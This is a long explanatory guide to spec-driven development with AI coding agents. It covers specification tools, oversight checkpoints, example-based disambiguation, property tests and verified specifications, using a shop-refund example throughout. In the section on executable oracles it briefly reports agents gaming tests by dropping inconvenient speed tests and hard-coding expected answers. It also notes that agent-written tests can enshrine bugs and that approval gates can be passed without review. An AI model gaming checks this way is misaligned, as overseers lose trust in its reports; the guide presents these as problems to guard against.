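Someone can check each criterion without reading code. They can check the fourth by issuing a refund and looking at the record. The third states a result and leaves the method to the agent. Excluding delivery charges settles a decision the original request left open and gives the agent less reason to build something nobody wanted. The last line shows a reviewer that the owner noticed the choice and doesn't mind how the agent makes it.

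The owner's general instruction to ask about money, personal data and irreversible steps should go outside the specification, since it applies to every job. Spec Kit has a document of project principles for such rules, called a constitution, and Kiro has "steering files".

*Spec-Driven Development* advises writing enough detail to remove ambiguity and no more. If a requirement has only one reasonable reading, extra words merely constrain the implementation. Removing every ambiguity is slightly more than necessary, because an ambiguity does no harm if the owner would accept every reading. Two ambiguities in the refund specification are more serious.

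An assistant could get round the €100 limit by refunding a €150 order in two payments of €75. The owner can fix this by applying the limit to the total refunded on an order. The voucher rule is also unclear when a customer returns only some of the items. Suppose a customer paid for a €60 order with a €20 voucher and €40 by card, then returned an item worth €30. If the software splits the refund in the same proportion as the payment, the customer gets a €10 voucher and €20 on the card. If it restores the voucher first, the customer gets a €20 voucher and €10 on the card.

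Kiro has an optional analysis for problems like these. Sharma explains in *Specs just got faster (and smarter)* that it generates several interpretations of each requirement and, where they differ, asks the person to choose between two. The person still has to know the right answer. A separate step uses automated logic to find requirements that contradict each other and situations that no requirement covers. Sharma works on Kiro and gives no figures for how many problems the analysis finds.

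At this stage, each correction takes a sentence. OpenSpec makes the same argument for planning in general, that a misunderstanding is much easier to correct in a one-paragraph proposal than after the agent has written 400 lines of code. freeCodeCamp's *How to stop letting AI agents guess your requirements* adds that without a specification, the person discovers the agent's hidden decisions during testing.

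### Moving the checkpoints

The position of the checkpoints determines in how much detail a person oversees the work. A checkpoint after the specification lets them check purpose and behaviour, and one after the plan lets them check design. To check individual lines of code, they need a checkpoint after the agent has written some code. Spec Kit's built-in workflow pauses after the specification and after the plan, but not after the code is written, so by default a person oversees the work down to the level of design.

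A team can change this with a short file that edits the workflow. The following one adds a stop after the coding step, which Spec Kit calls "implement":

```yaml
id: "voucher-review"
extends: "speckit"
edits:
  - insert_after: implement
    step:
      id: review-code
      type: gate
      message: "Read the voucher code before continuing."
      options: [approve, reject]
      on_reject: abort
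```

The edit `remove: review-plan` would remove the stop after the plan. The team could also set a checkpoint to pause for another attempt after a rejection instead of ending the run.

The other tools offer coarser controls. In Kiro, a person can run tasks one at a time and look at the result of each, or run them all. Kiro's *Quick Spec* describes a mode without approvals between documents, in which the agent asks its questions at the start, then drafts the requirements, design and tasks in one go. OpenSpec can also produce its documents one by one or all together, and recommends the slower way for complex changes and for people who are still working out what they want.

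Different parts of a program can have different checkpoints if each has its own specification. Kiro recommends separate specifications for separate features anyway, and gives the example of an online shop with one for payments and another for the product catalogue. The shop owner might arrange the refund work like this:

| Part | Oversight depth | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Voucher rules | Individual lines of code | After the specification, the plan and the code |
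| Refund page | Behaviour | After the specification |
| Emails telling customers about a refund | Purpose | None until somebody tries the finished feature |

If the owner doesn't read code, a programmer would have to review the last two checkpoints for the voucher rules, because a checkpoint is useful only if the reviewer can find mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a draft has a 30% chance of containing a serious misunderstanding that would take 10 extra hours to fix once the code exists. A reader who catches half of these misunderstandings saves 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 hours on average, so the checkpoint saves time overall if reading the draft takes less than 1.5 hours. Stopping for approval from an owner who can't follow a database design only delays the work, because they will catch none of its faults.

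People can also approve a document without reading it. A Kiro tutorial, *Using specs for complex work*, tells users they can type "LGTM" ("looks good to me") to move on from the design. Tessl's *Spec Before Code* is stricter. It does not count silence as approval, nor "just do it" from someone who has not reviewed the specification, and it does not let the agent approve the specification on its own judgement. However, it does accept "looks good", and an agent cannot reliably tell whether the person who typed that has read the specification. Kiro suggests its mode without approvals to people who rarely edit the requirements or design, which is reasonable if the drafts are good but risky if those people have stopped reading them.

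What makes the agent stop also matters. In a Spec Kit workflow, a separate program runs the steps and pauses between them. Tessl's method consists entirely of written guidance, so the stop depends on the agent obeying it. Tang and colleagues found that the most common kind of misalignment was breaking an explicit constraint, so for an important part of the program it is better to have software enforce the stop.

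Even an enforced checkpoint can let unreviewed work through. Spec Kit lets a team supply the verdict as a setting, which is useful for automation, but if the default is "approve", the workflow passes the checkpoint on the first run without waiting for a person. GitHub also warns that a checkpoint shows only its message and any attached file, not the command that will run next. Checkpoints also sit between steps, so if the conversion of old refund records is one of many tasks inside the coding step, the workflow will not pause just before it. The team would have to make the conversion a separate step and put a checkpoint in front of it.

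Not every change needs a specification. Tessl exempts typo fixes and formatting that do not alter behaviour. It also allows emergency repairs to go ahead, provided somebody writes the specification afterwards.

### How much authority the specification has

The tools differ in what happens to the specification once the code exists. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes three degrees of authority. Suppose that a year later the shop wants to raise the assistants' refund limit from €100 to €150:

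- In spec-first development, the team wrote the specification for the original job and then dropped it. The owner describes the new limit in a fresh request, and the code is the only reliable record of the other rules.
- In spec-anchored development, the team has kept the specification alongside the code. It changes the limit in both.
- In spec-as-source development, the specification takes the place of the code as the thing people maintain. The owner changes the number there and a machine regenerates the code, which nobody edits by hand.

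*Spec-Driven Development* recommends the first for prototypes and one-off features and the second for most software in regular use. It considers the third practical only where people already trust the generator. Car makers, for example, build control systems as diagrams in a program called Simulink, which generates C code that no one edits.

OpenSpec follows the second approach. It keeps one set of specifications describing how the system behaves now. Each change has its own folder, where the agent writes only the requirements that the change adds, modifies or removes. When the work is finished, OpenSpec applies these edits to the main set. The specification of the refund limit would therefore still exist a year later, although its accuracy would depend on whether every change in between went through the same process.

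Tessl tried to bring the third approach to ordinary software. In September 2025, it opened requests for access to a test version of its Framework (Podjarny, *Announcing Tessl's Products to Unlock the Power of Agents*, 2025). The company paused development the same year and removed the Framework from its command-line tool, according to the conference page for *Coding Agents Don't Scale Themselves. Neither Do Your Teams* (2026), a talk by Debois of Tessl. The stated reason was a decision to concentrate on other products, so the withdrawal does not show that the idea failed. Tessl's *Changelog* now deals mainly with reusable instructions for agents and ways to test them. The company's current specification method is spec-anchored because it keeps specifications, code and tests side by side.

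Microsoft's internal IT organisation says that it also treats its specifications as living documents. In *Engineering the Frontier Firm*, Orint and Hirning (2026) write that AI tools made individual developers faster without making their teams more productive. They blame handovers between people, because some of the original intent was lost at each one. Teams now agree on the business purpose and acceptance criteria in a shared specification before they start building. The account explains why a large organisation might want lasting specifications, but it is not independent evidence that they work. Microsoft is describing its own practice, which it presents as a model for customers, and it owns GitHub, which makes Spec Kit.

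### What Böckeler found unclear

Böckeler, a software developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl's Framework in September 2025. She found that people used "spec" for many different things and that "spec-driven development" had no stable definition. She proposed reserving "spec" for structured, natural-language documents that describe what software should do and that an agent uses for a particular job. She called the general project notes that apply to every job a "memory bank", as some tools already did.

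A more practical complaint was that the tools often left unclear how to maintain a specification over time. Every Kiro example she found covered a single task or feature, without explaining how to keep the requirements current across later ones. Kiro's documentation now describes how to revise a specification. A person edits the requirements, has the agent update the design to match, and then generates tasks for the difference. Someone still has to remember to update the specification when a change begins in the code.

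She also found two of the three tools harder to introduce into an existing codebase than into a new project. GitHub has since published a guide for existing codebases, and OpenSpec describes only the changes, so a team need not document the whole application first. The consultancy EPAM tried Spec Kit on an existing portal, adding a feedback form that had to work with the portal's usage tracking and follow its patterns. EPAM's *Using Spec Kit for brownfield codebase* reports that the tool required human oversight and effort up front, and that each phase called for different expertise. The trial covered only one feature, but it suggests that a team should plan for review as well as setup.

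Böckeler's remaining concern was that the tools are hard to evaluate. A fair trial would cover small and large problems, in new and existing code, with someone reviewing every document properly. She said that she still had many questions about how the approach works in real life and would need to hear from people who had used it on real code for some time. The changes to the tools address some of her complaints about how they work, but only evidence from use, including what people write in their specifications, can show whether the extra documents are worth the effort.

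### The waterfall objection

Another common objection is that spec-driven development revives the waterfall method, in which a team finishes all its planning before it builds anything. People learn what they need partly by building, but a team that has approved a detailed plan may be reluctant to change it, even when the work shows that it was wrong.

Fission-AI's *OpenSpec*, the project's GitHub page, accepts this criticism of older methods and of its competitors, calling Spec Kit thorough but heavyweight, with "rigid phase gates". OpenSpec orders its documents so that the agent has the information it needs for the next one. If the design proves wrong during coding, the person edits it and carries on. The page acknowledges that this freedom requires discipline, because nothing stops a change from growing to cover several features.

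The description of Spec Kit comes from a competitor and is only partly fair. Rejecting a document ends the run by default, but a team can change that setting or remove the checkpoint. Kiro is built to let people revise requirements after the design exists, and it updates the later documents to match. Sharma admits that approving every phase could be "more process than the problem requires" for a feature whose scope was already clear, which is why Kiro made the approvals optional.

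These specifications are also smaller, normally covering one feature where a waterfall plan covers a whole project. *Spec-Driven Development* recommends building even that feature in small pieces, with a check after each. If the voucher rule turns out to be wrong, the shop loses some work on refunds rather than a year's work on the entire site.

That answers the objection for teams that go back and revise, but not for a team that puts all its checkpoints before the coding and treats approval as final. Some of the Upwork clients' requirements came out late, and the agents that Trinh and colleagues tested noticed many gaps only after starting work. Even the most careful review at the first checkpoint would not have revealed all of these. Where such discoveries are likely, as in the payment company's handling of partial refunds, the owner should approve a shorter specification and keep a checkpoint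 for after the first working version.

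## Settling open decisions with examples and tests

The refund specification left open how to split a refund between card and voucher when a customer returns only part of an order. The owner may know what a particular customer should get but struggle to put the rule into words. Suppose a customer paid for €100 of goods with €80 on a card and a €20 voucher, then returned a €50 item. One program might refund €50 to the card, while another might refund €40 to the card and €10 as a new voucher. The owner can choose between these results without reading code or logic.

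This order is a distinguishing input, an input on which two candidate programs give different results. Several research tools use such inputs to settle open decisions, in a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI model writes several candidate programs from the same request.
2. The tool runs them on many inputs and picks one on which their results differ.
3. It shows the person that input and the results.
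4. The person picks the right result, or answers that none is right or that the case cannot occur.
5. The tool saves the answer as a test and discards every candidate that fails it.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the remaining candidates agree on every input it tries, or the person would accept any of them.

Suppose the agent writes four refund programs. The table shows their results for two orders, each paid with €80 on a card and a €20 voucher.

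| Program | How it splits a refund | Customer returns one of two €50 items | Customer returns the €30 item and keeps the €70 one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card first, voucher last | €50 card | €30 card |
| B | In the proportion the customer paid | €40 card, €10 voucher | €24 card, €6 voucher |
| C | Voucher first, card last | €30 card, €20 voucher | €10 card, €20 voucher |
| D | An equal share of the voucher for each item, the rest to the card | €40 card, €10 voucher | €20 card, €10 voucher |

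If the owner picks €40 and €10 for the first order, A and C are ruled out. B and D give the same result for that order only because its two items cost the same, so the tool shows the second order. If the owner then picks €24 and €6, only B is left. Both answers remain as tests, which can catch a mistake if an agent later rewrites the refund code.

Each answer rules out every program that gives a different result for that order, including programs the agent never wrote. But it settles only that order, so another program could match B on both orders and still go wrong when a voucher covers the whole price.

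### Finding a distinguishing input

Most orders would waste the owner's time, because all four programs give the same result if the customer didn't use a voucher or returns everything. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes an automatic search that starts from a few valid inputs, makes many small variations on them (a technique called fuzzing), and runs every candidate program on every input. It groups the candidates whose results all match. If there is more than one group, at least one input distinguishes them.

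Random variations can miss the unusual cases that matter. In *Semantic Voting* (2026), an AI model first names kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates. Each kind then gets several concrete values. For refunds, the kinds might include a voucher worth more than the order and a customer who returns items one at a time.

Neither search helps if every candidate contains the same mistake, because then the candidates' results never differ. Using more than one AI model to write the candidates makes a shared mistake less likely.

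### TiCoder

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) introduced TiCoder, an early version of the loop for AI-written code, but tested it only with simulated users. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) added a study with people.

TiCoder has an AI model write both candidate programs and tests, where each test pairs an input with a proposed result. It runs every test on every candidate and first shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly. If a test t passes on G⁺ candidates and fails on G⁻, its score is

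score(t) = min(G⁺, G⁻) ÷ max(G⁺, G⁻)

or 0 if both are zero. Suppose the agent writes ten refund programs: four like A, three like B, one like C and two like D. For the order with two €50 items, the test "€40 goes to the card" passes on five and fails on five, so it scores 1. The test "€30 goes to the card" passes on one and fails on nine, so it scores about 0.11. The first test removes half of the candidates whichever way the owner answers. If every question did that, seven would be enough to reduce 100 candidates to one.

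The user can reply that a test should pass, that it should fail, or that the case is undefined. In a second version of TiCoder, a user who rejects a test can also give the correct result. Candidates that crash don't count towards a test's score, so a useless test sometimes scores well. In one exercise, 8 candidates passed a test with an empty list, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. This test had the highest score, but the function had no defined result for an empty list, so the user's answer eliminated no candidates.

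Fifteen people took part in the study, six from industry and nine from academia. (Lahiri later described them all as professional developers.) Each did three short tasks, one under each condition. Every task started with four faulty programs and one correct one, and participants had to decide which, if any, was correct.

| What participants did first | Correct answers | Average time | Mental load (0–100) |
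|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; they saw all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Accepted or rejected two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied the results for two inputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as were both reductions in mental load. The improvement to 64% and the differences in time were not significant. The researchers had chosen tests that would eliminate at least one faulty program, which a real tool cannot guarantee.

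The participants found it easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that result accepted it. When participants had to supply the result, half of them answered 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder discards every correct program.

Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated a user who never made mistakes. On a set of short Python exercises, the model GPT-4-32k got 67% right on its own, 82% after one accept-or-reject answer from this user and 84% after five. At least one of its 100 candidates was correct for 87% of the exercises, so no method of choosing among them could do better than that. Current models solve nearly all exercises of this kind, which makes these figures mainly of historical interest, but even with a better model the owner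 still has to specify which voucher rule they prefer.

The later *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) presents Socrates, a system that asks users to choose between general descriptions of behaviour, each covering a whole class of inputs. Its users answered more accurately than those who judged single inputs. For the shop, the question might be whether vouchers are returned first, last or in proportion. One answer would cover many orders, but the owner would have to understand a general rule, which examples are meant to avoid.

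### Regular expressions and other restricted languages

For some small languages, software can compute exactly where two candidates differ, without trial runs. A regular expression, for instance, is a pattern that describes a set of strings, such as all valid dates. A tool can compute the set of strings that one expression accepts and another rejects, then choose an example from it. A team at Brown University used this method in a tool called PICK. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, ECOOP 2026) presents the tool.

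PICK gets about four candidates from an AI model and shows the user two strings at a time to accept or reject. A candidate gets a vote against it whenever it disagrees with the user, and drops out after two. It gets a vote in favour only when it matches a string the user accepts, and it needs at least one to win, so no candidate can win merely because the user rejected everything else. In one run, a user wanted an expression for Unix file paths:

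| String | User's verdict | Candidates that disagree | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | Accept | 2 and 3 | |
| `../a/` | Accept | 1 and 3 | 3 drops out |
| `/a` | Accept | 2 and 3 | 2 drops out |
| `//` | Reject | 1 | 1 drops out, 4 wins |

Prasad and colleagues originally eliminated a candidate after a single vote, but many participants in early trials ended up with no candidates. Suppose a person misjudges one example in ten and the correct candidate faces three examples. The chance of eliminating it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, with a one-vote rule and about 3% with a two-vote rule. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but someone who has misunderstood the task may make the same mistake every time. PICK also keeps past verdicts on screen so that users can compare and change them.

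The researchers tested PICK on regular expressions and on access-control policies, which determine who may do what with which data. For each condition, they recruited 50 people online who had programming experience. One group chose directly from a list of candidates. The other two judged examples, one with the list visible and one with it hidden. The table shows how many people got each problem right.

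| Problem | Chose from the list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times in 24-hour format | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Valid dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounts | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

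Judging examples gave better results on every problem, although the difference was not statistically significant for variable names or for servers and firewalls. Among the people who chose from the list, none of the thirteen who regularly used regular expressions got both the first problem and the dates right, even though they had experience.

The result for dates probably overstates how well PICK works. None of the candidates was correct, so the right outcome was to eliminate them all, which a confused user could also do by accident. On the access-control problems, where a correct candidate existed, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely to eliminate every candidate as those who chose from the list. Still, ending up with no policy is safer than ending up with a subtly wrong one, because the user knows there is a problem.

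A third study used linear temporal logic, a notation for describing how a system behaves over time. It can express rules such as "whenever the red light is on, the blue light comes on then or later". Newcomers using PICK were right 56% of the time, while people trained in the notation were right 43% and 44% of the time in two earlier studies. But the trained people had to write a formula themselves, whereas the newcomers only judged examples and always had a correct candidate to find. The newcomers who succeeded needed a median of 8 to 16 judgements per problem, which seems reasonable for a voucher rule but too many for every small decision in a shop.

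Prasad and colleagues left out the database language SQL, partly because its results are hard to judge. A query's result is meaningful only for a particular database, and a person might have to redo the calculation to check a total over thousands of rows. The shop owner would have the same trouble with an annual sales report, but could check the refund rule's result for a two-item order in their head.

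### Choices that do not show in the results

For some important decisions, no input in normal use reveals which option a program uses. For example, customers can log in equally well to a program that stores passwords safely and to one that stores them in a form thieves can easily crack.

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows a programmer such choices in the code itself. An AI model writes code in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns probabilities to several possible next tokens. Most tools show only the token the model picked. HiLDe also has the model complete the line with each alternative. A second model then explains how each version differs and rates how much the difference matters.

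HiLDe highlights a handful of places where the choice seems important. The model's uncertainty is a poor guide to these places, because a model may have high uncertainty about a variable's name but low uncertainty when it writes a popular but insecure function. HiLDe therefore combines the uncertainty with the second model's rating. When the programmer selects an alternative, HiLDe generates ten versions of the remaining code and keeps the one closest to the original.

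Eighteen people, sixteen of them students, each completed four short programming tasks that were likely to produce insecure code. They did two with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that could show up to five complete alternatives. Nobody told them to focus on security. Their code averaged 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe (2.67 versus 3.89). Every password solution written with the ordinary assistant used an insecure method, because that assistant never suggested a more secure one.

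The participants took longer to accept a suggestion, 76 seconds compared with 36. HiLDe also failed to prevent some mistakes. In a task about restricting access to one folder, many participants chose a safer alternative that stopped one kind of attack, but none chose the one that would have stopped the other. Some participants lost earlier choices when a later choice made HiLDe regenerate the code, and a few found the number of options overwhelming.

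HiLDe suits a programmer working on a few sensitive lines, because the user has to read code and make choices one token at a time. The shop owner could not use it. For password storage, the owner would do better to require a recognised safe method in the specification and ask a programmer to check it.

### Property-based tests

A property-based test covers many cases, rather than the single case an example covers. The person states something that must always be true, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of random inputs to look for a case where it is false. For refunds, two useful properties are that no refund is negative and that card refunds on an order never total more than the card payment.

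These properties expose a bug in program D, which returns an equal share of the voucher for each item. Suppose a customer places an order that the owner might never have thought of, with a €95 item and a €5 item, again paid with €80 on a card and a €20 voucher. If the customer returns the €5 item, D issues a €10 voucher and has to charge the card €5 to make up the difference.

Program B can fail too if it rounds each refund separately. Suppose a customer pays for three €10 items with €20 on a card and a €10 voucher, then returns them one at a time. B refunds €6.67 to the card each time, or €20.01 in total. Programs A and C satisfy both properties, as does B once the agent corrects the rounding. These tests therefore find bugs, but the examples are still needed to settle which rule the owner wants.

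*Effective LLM-Driven Code Generation with PYTHONESS* (Levin, Gwilt and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that accepts both kinds of test, written in code or plain English, and has an AI model revise its program until the program passes. The paper's example of a property is that each Fibonacci number must equal the sum of the two before it. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this property, so the tests also need an example or two, such as the first two numbers both being 1.

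They demonstrated the tool on a programming puzzle with 1,111 hidden tests. From the description alone, the model wrote a program that passed 42% of them. With nine examples added, it revised the program twice, and the final version passed all the hidden tests. The demonstration covered only one puzzle and used no property-based tests, but it suggests how much a few examples can add to a prose description.

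### Regehr's executable oracles

Regehr wants people to leave agents as few open choices as possible. In his original post of 26 March 2026, he sets the aim of "zero degrees of freedom" but admits that it is out of reach for now. He calls any program that automatically judges an AI's work an "executable oracle". Examples and property-based tests qualify, as do tools that measure speed or memory use.

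Regehr's main example is a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) written by Anthropic's Claude. It passed a large, demanding test suite but still had 34 serious bugs that made it translate programs incorrectly. Regehr writes that it would not have had these bugs if its developers had also used Csmith and YARPGen, two existing tools that generate random test programs for compilers. The compiler also produced slow code. Regehr guesses that counting the instructions this code executed would have helped the agent make it faster.

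A useless program can often satisfy a single oracle. For example, a program that never refunds anything satisfies both refund properties above. Regehr's remedy is to use opposing oracles. He asked OpenAI's Codex to write functions that help a compiler predict the values a program can produce. One oracle checked that the predictions were never wrong, which a function can achieve by predicting nothing. The other measured how precise the predictions were. With both oracles, Codex produced better functions than any he had seen in a real compiler or in his own group's earlier research. The owner could similarly add a rule that customers who return everything get back exactly what they paid.

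Agents also cheat. Regehr has seen them leave out inconvenient speed tests and hard-code the expected answers to particular tests. Random inputs make hard-coding more difficult, but he still recommends watching the agent work and inspecting the result.

Oracles can enforce only what somebody has decided. The refund rules above would accept program A as readily as a correct version of B, so the owner has to choose between them before an oracle can hold the agent to the choice. (Proving that a specification allows only one result goes further than testing can.)

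### Tests written by the agent

Coding agents also write their own tests, often after writing the code. Suppose an agent assumes that refunds go to the card first. It writes program A, then a test that expects €50 on the card, and reports that the test passed. The owner learns only that the program matches the agent's assumption.

Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests AI models generated after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than the rate for tests generated independently of the code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a model that treated a faulty result as intended and wrote a test requiring it. When given the correct version of the same code, the model wrote a test requiring the opposite result.

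Having the agent write tests from the specification, either before any code exists or in a separate session without access to the code, prevents the tests from copying a bug in the code. It doesn't resolve an ambiguity in the specification, because the second session may misread the same sentence in the same way. For the decisions that matter most, the owner should look at the expected results. A list of ten orders with the refund for each takes a few minutes to read and requires no knowledge of programming.

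### Lahiri's case for checkable specifications

Lahiri wants to make this kind of work routine. He uses "intent formalization" to mean automatically translating what a person wants into specifications that a machine can check, from single tests to full logical descriptions. He points out that AI produces code faster than people can review it, and that this code tends to look right even when it is wrong. Tools for checking code against a specification have existed for decades, but someone has to supply the specification. Since AI models can now draft specifications too, he thinks people should focus on getting the specifications right, starting with the points where different models would write different programs.

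The main difficulty is checking the specification itself, because only the user knows what they want. Lahiri proposes two measures that need only some trusted examples. A specification is sound if it accepts all the correct results, and complete to the extent that it rejects deliberately altered results.

A rule might require the card and voucher refunds to add up to the price of the returned item. For the €50 item, it accepts the owner's answer of €40 on the card and €10 on the voucher, so it is sound on that example. Of two altered answers, it rejects €41 and €10 but accepts €50 and €0, so it does not settle the voucher rule.

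Such measures can find gaps that experts overlook. Reviewers had given the label "strong" to a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but it did not require every shared element to appear in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

Lahiri cites an experiment on real bugs in large Java projects as evidence that AI can write useful specifications. AI models wrote conditions that the results of functions should meet, and these caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. He also cites the TiCoder study and a system that turned the written standards for 20 network data formats into verified code for reading them. These results show that the approach can work, but the conditions in the Java experiment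 missed most of the bugs, and Lahiri and his collaborators did much of the research he cites.

*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) provides some independent support. The tool breaks a description into small parts, translates each into logic separately, and checks even a half-finished specification against the user's examples. Lee and Heo illustrate this with a puzzle about squares on a grid, whose only example uses row 1 of a one-row grid. If the AI model numbered the rows from 0 by mistake, the tool would reject that part before the model wrote the rest. On sets of programming puzzles, Expecto produced 1.2 to 2.8 times as many correct specifications as methods that had a model write everything at once.

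Most of this evidence comes from short, self-contained functions. Lahiri acknowledges that real software also changes stored data, does several things at once and depends on other systems, and that generating many candidates becomes expensive for large pieces of code. For example, a team wouldn't want to run a hundred candidates for a refund program that contacts the payment company, because they could send real money. The team can avoid this by separating the refund calculation from the code that sends the refund, and using examples and random tests on the calculation alone.

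## Specifying a part completely

Random tests can try thousands of orders on the refund calculation, but not every possible order. For a part that matters enough, a team can write a specification that allows exactly one output for each input, and have an AI model supply the code and a mathematical proof that the code produces that output. A verifier then checks the proof. If the specification is right, nobody has to read the code to check that its results are correct.

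Such a specification takes the form of a contract, whose two kinds of condition are called preconditions (before the function runs) and postconditions (after it). Take a function that returns the first position of a number x in a list, or −1 if x isn't there. Wang and Sun (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, give it the precondition that the program can read the whole list, and three postconditions:

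- If the result is −1, x is nowhere in the list.
- If the result is 0 or more, x is at that position.
- If the result is 0 or more, x is at no earlier position.

To prove these for lists of every length, the verifier needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. Here the invariant might be that if the program hasn't found x, x is not in the part it has searched. A correct program can fail verification because its invariants are missing or because its structure hides what the proof needs. In Wang and Sun's example, the verifier ran out of time on one version of the function but proved a simpler version with suitable invariants.

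Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, writes that it is practically impossible to get both the specification and the code right on the first attempt. A team therefore writes a little of each, tries to prove that they match, and corrects whichever is wrong. Meyer thinks the effort is worthwhile because small error rates add up. If each of 1,000 parts independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that they are all correct is only 37%.

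The three postconditions, as printed, are themselves incomplete. A function that always returns −2 satisfies all of them, because none applies to a result below −1. The verifier checks only what the specification requires, so it would accept that function.

### One output for every input

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, close such gaps with an unambiguity constraint, the requirement that a specification allow exactly one output for each valid input. Write pre(x) for the preconditions on an input x, and q(x, o) for the statement that the specification allows output o for that input. The first condition is

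∀x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

In words, if the specification allows two outputs for the same valid input, they must be the same output. A specification that allowed no output at all would also meet this condition, so there is a second one, existence:

∀x: pre(x) ⇒ ∃o: q(x, o)

The specification must allow at least one output for every valid input. The AI model has to prove both conditions and that its code is correct.

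Suppose the shop sells any three items for £10 and has to know what each one cost in case a customer returns it. The specification requires the three shares to be whole pennies, to add up to 1,000 pence and to differ by at most one penny. If m is the smallest share, every share is m or m + 1. Since 1,000 = 3 × 333 + 1, two items must get 333 pence and one must get 334. The specification doesn't determine which item gets the extra penny, so it allows three answers:

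- 334, 333, 333
- 333, 334, 333
- 333, 333, 334

The unambiguity proof would fail. Adding the requirement "larger shares first" leaves only 334, 333, 333. In Djinnlang, the specification language that Henniger and colleagues designed, the general rule might look like this, assuming somebody has defined `sum`:

```
func split(total: int, n: int) -> shares: seq<int>
requires total >= 0
requires n >= 1:
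  |shares| = n
  sum(shares) = total
  for i in 0..n:
    for j in 0..n:
      shares[i] <= shares[j] + 1
  for i in 0..n-1:
    shares[i] >= shares[i+1]
```

The existence proof catches different mistakes. It would fail without the precondition that there is at least one item, because nobody can divide 1,000 pence among zero items. It would also fail if the owner required all shares to be equal. Equal shares work for 999 pence, so a few convenient examples might miss the problem, but a proof has to cover 1,000 pence too.

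### How Djinnlang works

A Djinnlang program, published as a research prototype in September 2026, consists entirely of specifications. It becomes working software in five steps:

1. A person writes the specification, with or without help from an AI.
2. A translator, which contains no AI, converts it into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The translator leaves blanks for the code and for every proof the model must supply.
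3. A coding agent fills in the blanks.
4. A checking program translates the specification again, in case the agent altered the first translation. It confirms that the agent changed nothing outside the blanks and searches for four constructs that could bypass a proof. Dafny then checks the proofs, and any errors go back to the agent.
5. Dafny's compiler turns the accepted code into a program.

The language looks like ordinary code, but the lines of a function are statements that must all be true, and their order does not matter. This lets a person define the conversion of text to a number, for instance, by asking for whichever number would print as that text. An "if" without an "else" leaves the output unspecified when the condition is false, so the unambiguity check will often reject it.

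A person can also write ambiguous building blocks, called relations, as long as a function that uses them resolves the ambiguity. For example, a relation might allow every rearrangement of a list. A sorting function that uses it also requires ascending order, which leaves only one possible result.

Henniger and colleagues encourage people to repeat themselves in specifications. Their specification for printing a number defines each digit by a formula, then adds the redundant requirement that each character lie between "0" and "9". If somebody types 100 instead of 10 in the formula, the two statements contradict each other and the existence proof fails.

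They tested the approach on three programs. The first solves Sudoku puzzles. Because a puzzle may have several solutions, the specification requires the one that comes first in numerical order, or a report that none exists. The second compresses data in the LZ77 format and must produce the fewest possible tokens, the units of that format. The third, a virtual machine, runs programs written in a small programming language and must stop after exactly the number of steps allowed.

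Two AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, worked from the same specifications, which an AI had drafted and the researchers had checked. Each model produced a first verified version and then had one round to make it faster. The table gives the line counts before and after that round.

| Program | Specification | Fable 5.1: code | Fable 5.1: proof | GPT-6 Astra: code | GPT-6 Astra: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
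| Sudoku | 70 | 303, then 448 | 929, then 1,274 | 76, then 197 | 348, then 468 |
| LZ77 | 81 | 448, then 545 | 2,339, then 2,585 | 72, then 210 | 206, then 356 |
| Virtual machine | 166 | 257, then 1,440 | 655, then 2,564 | 187, then 359 | 395, then 514 |

Both models supplied all 256 required pieces of code and proof, correcting their attempts as the verifier reported errors. They differed greatly in cost and in how fast the finished programs ran:

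| Program and model | Time to first verified version | Estimated cost of that version | Speed test | First version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, Fable 5.1 | 1.8 hours | $51 | Hard puzzles | 0.65 s | 0.13 s |
| Sudoku, GPT-6 Astra | 13 minutes | $4 | Hard puzzles | Over 900 s | 47.8 s |
| LZ77, Fable 5.1 | 6.3 hours | $236 | 4 MB of text | 0.91 s | 0.63 s |
| LZ77, GPT-6 Astra | 23 minutes | $9 | 4 MB of text | Crashed | 25.6 s |
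| Virtual machine, Fable 5.1 | 1.3 hours | $73 | A billion steps | 76.9 s | 18.5 s |
| Virtual machine, GPT-6 Astra | 13 minutes | $3 | A billion steps | 211.7 s | 189.3 s |

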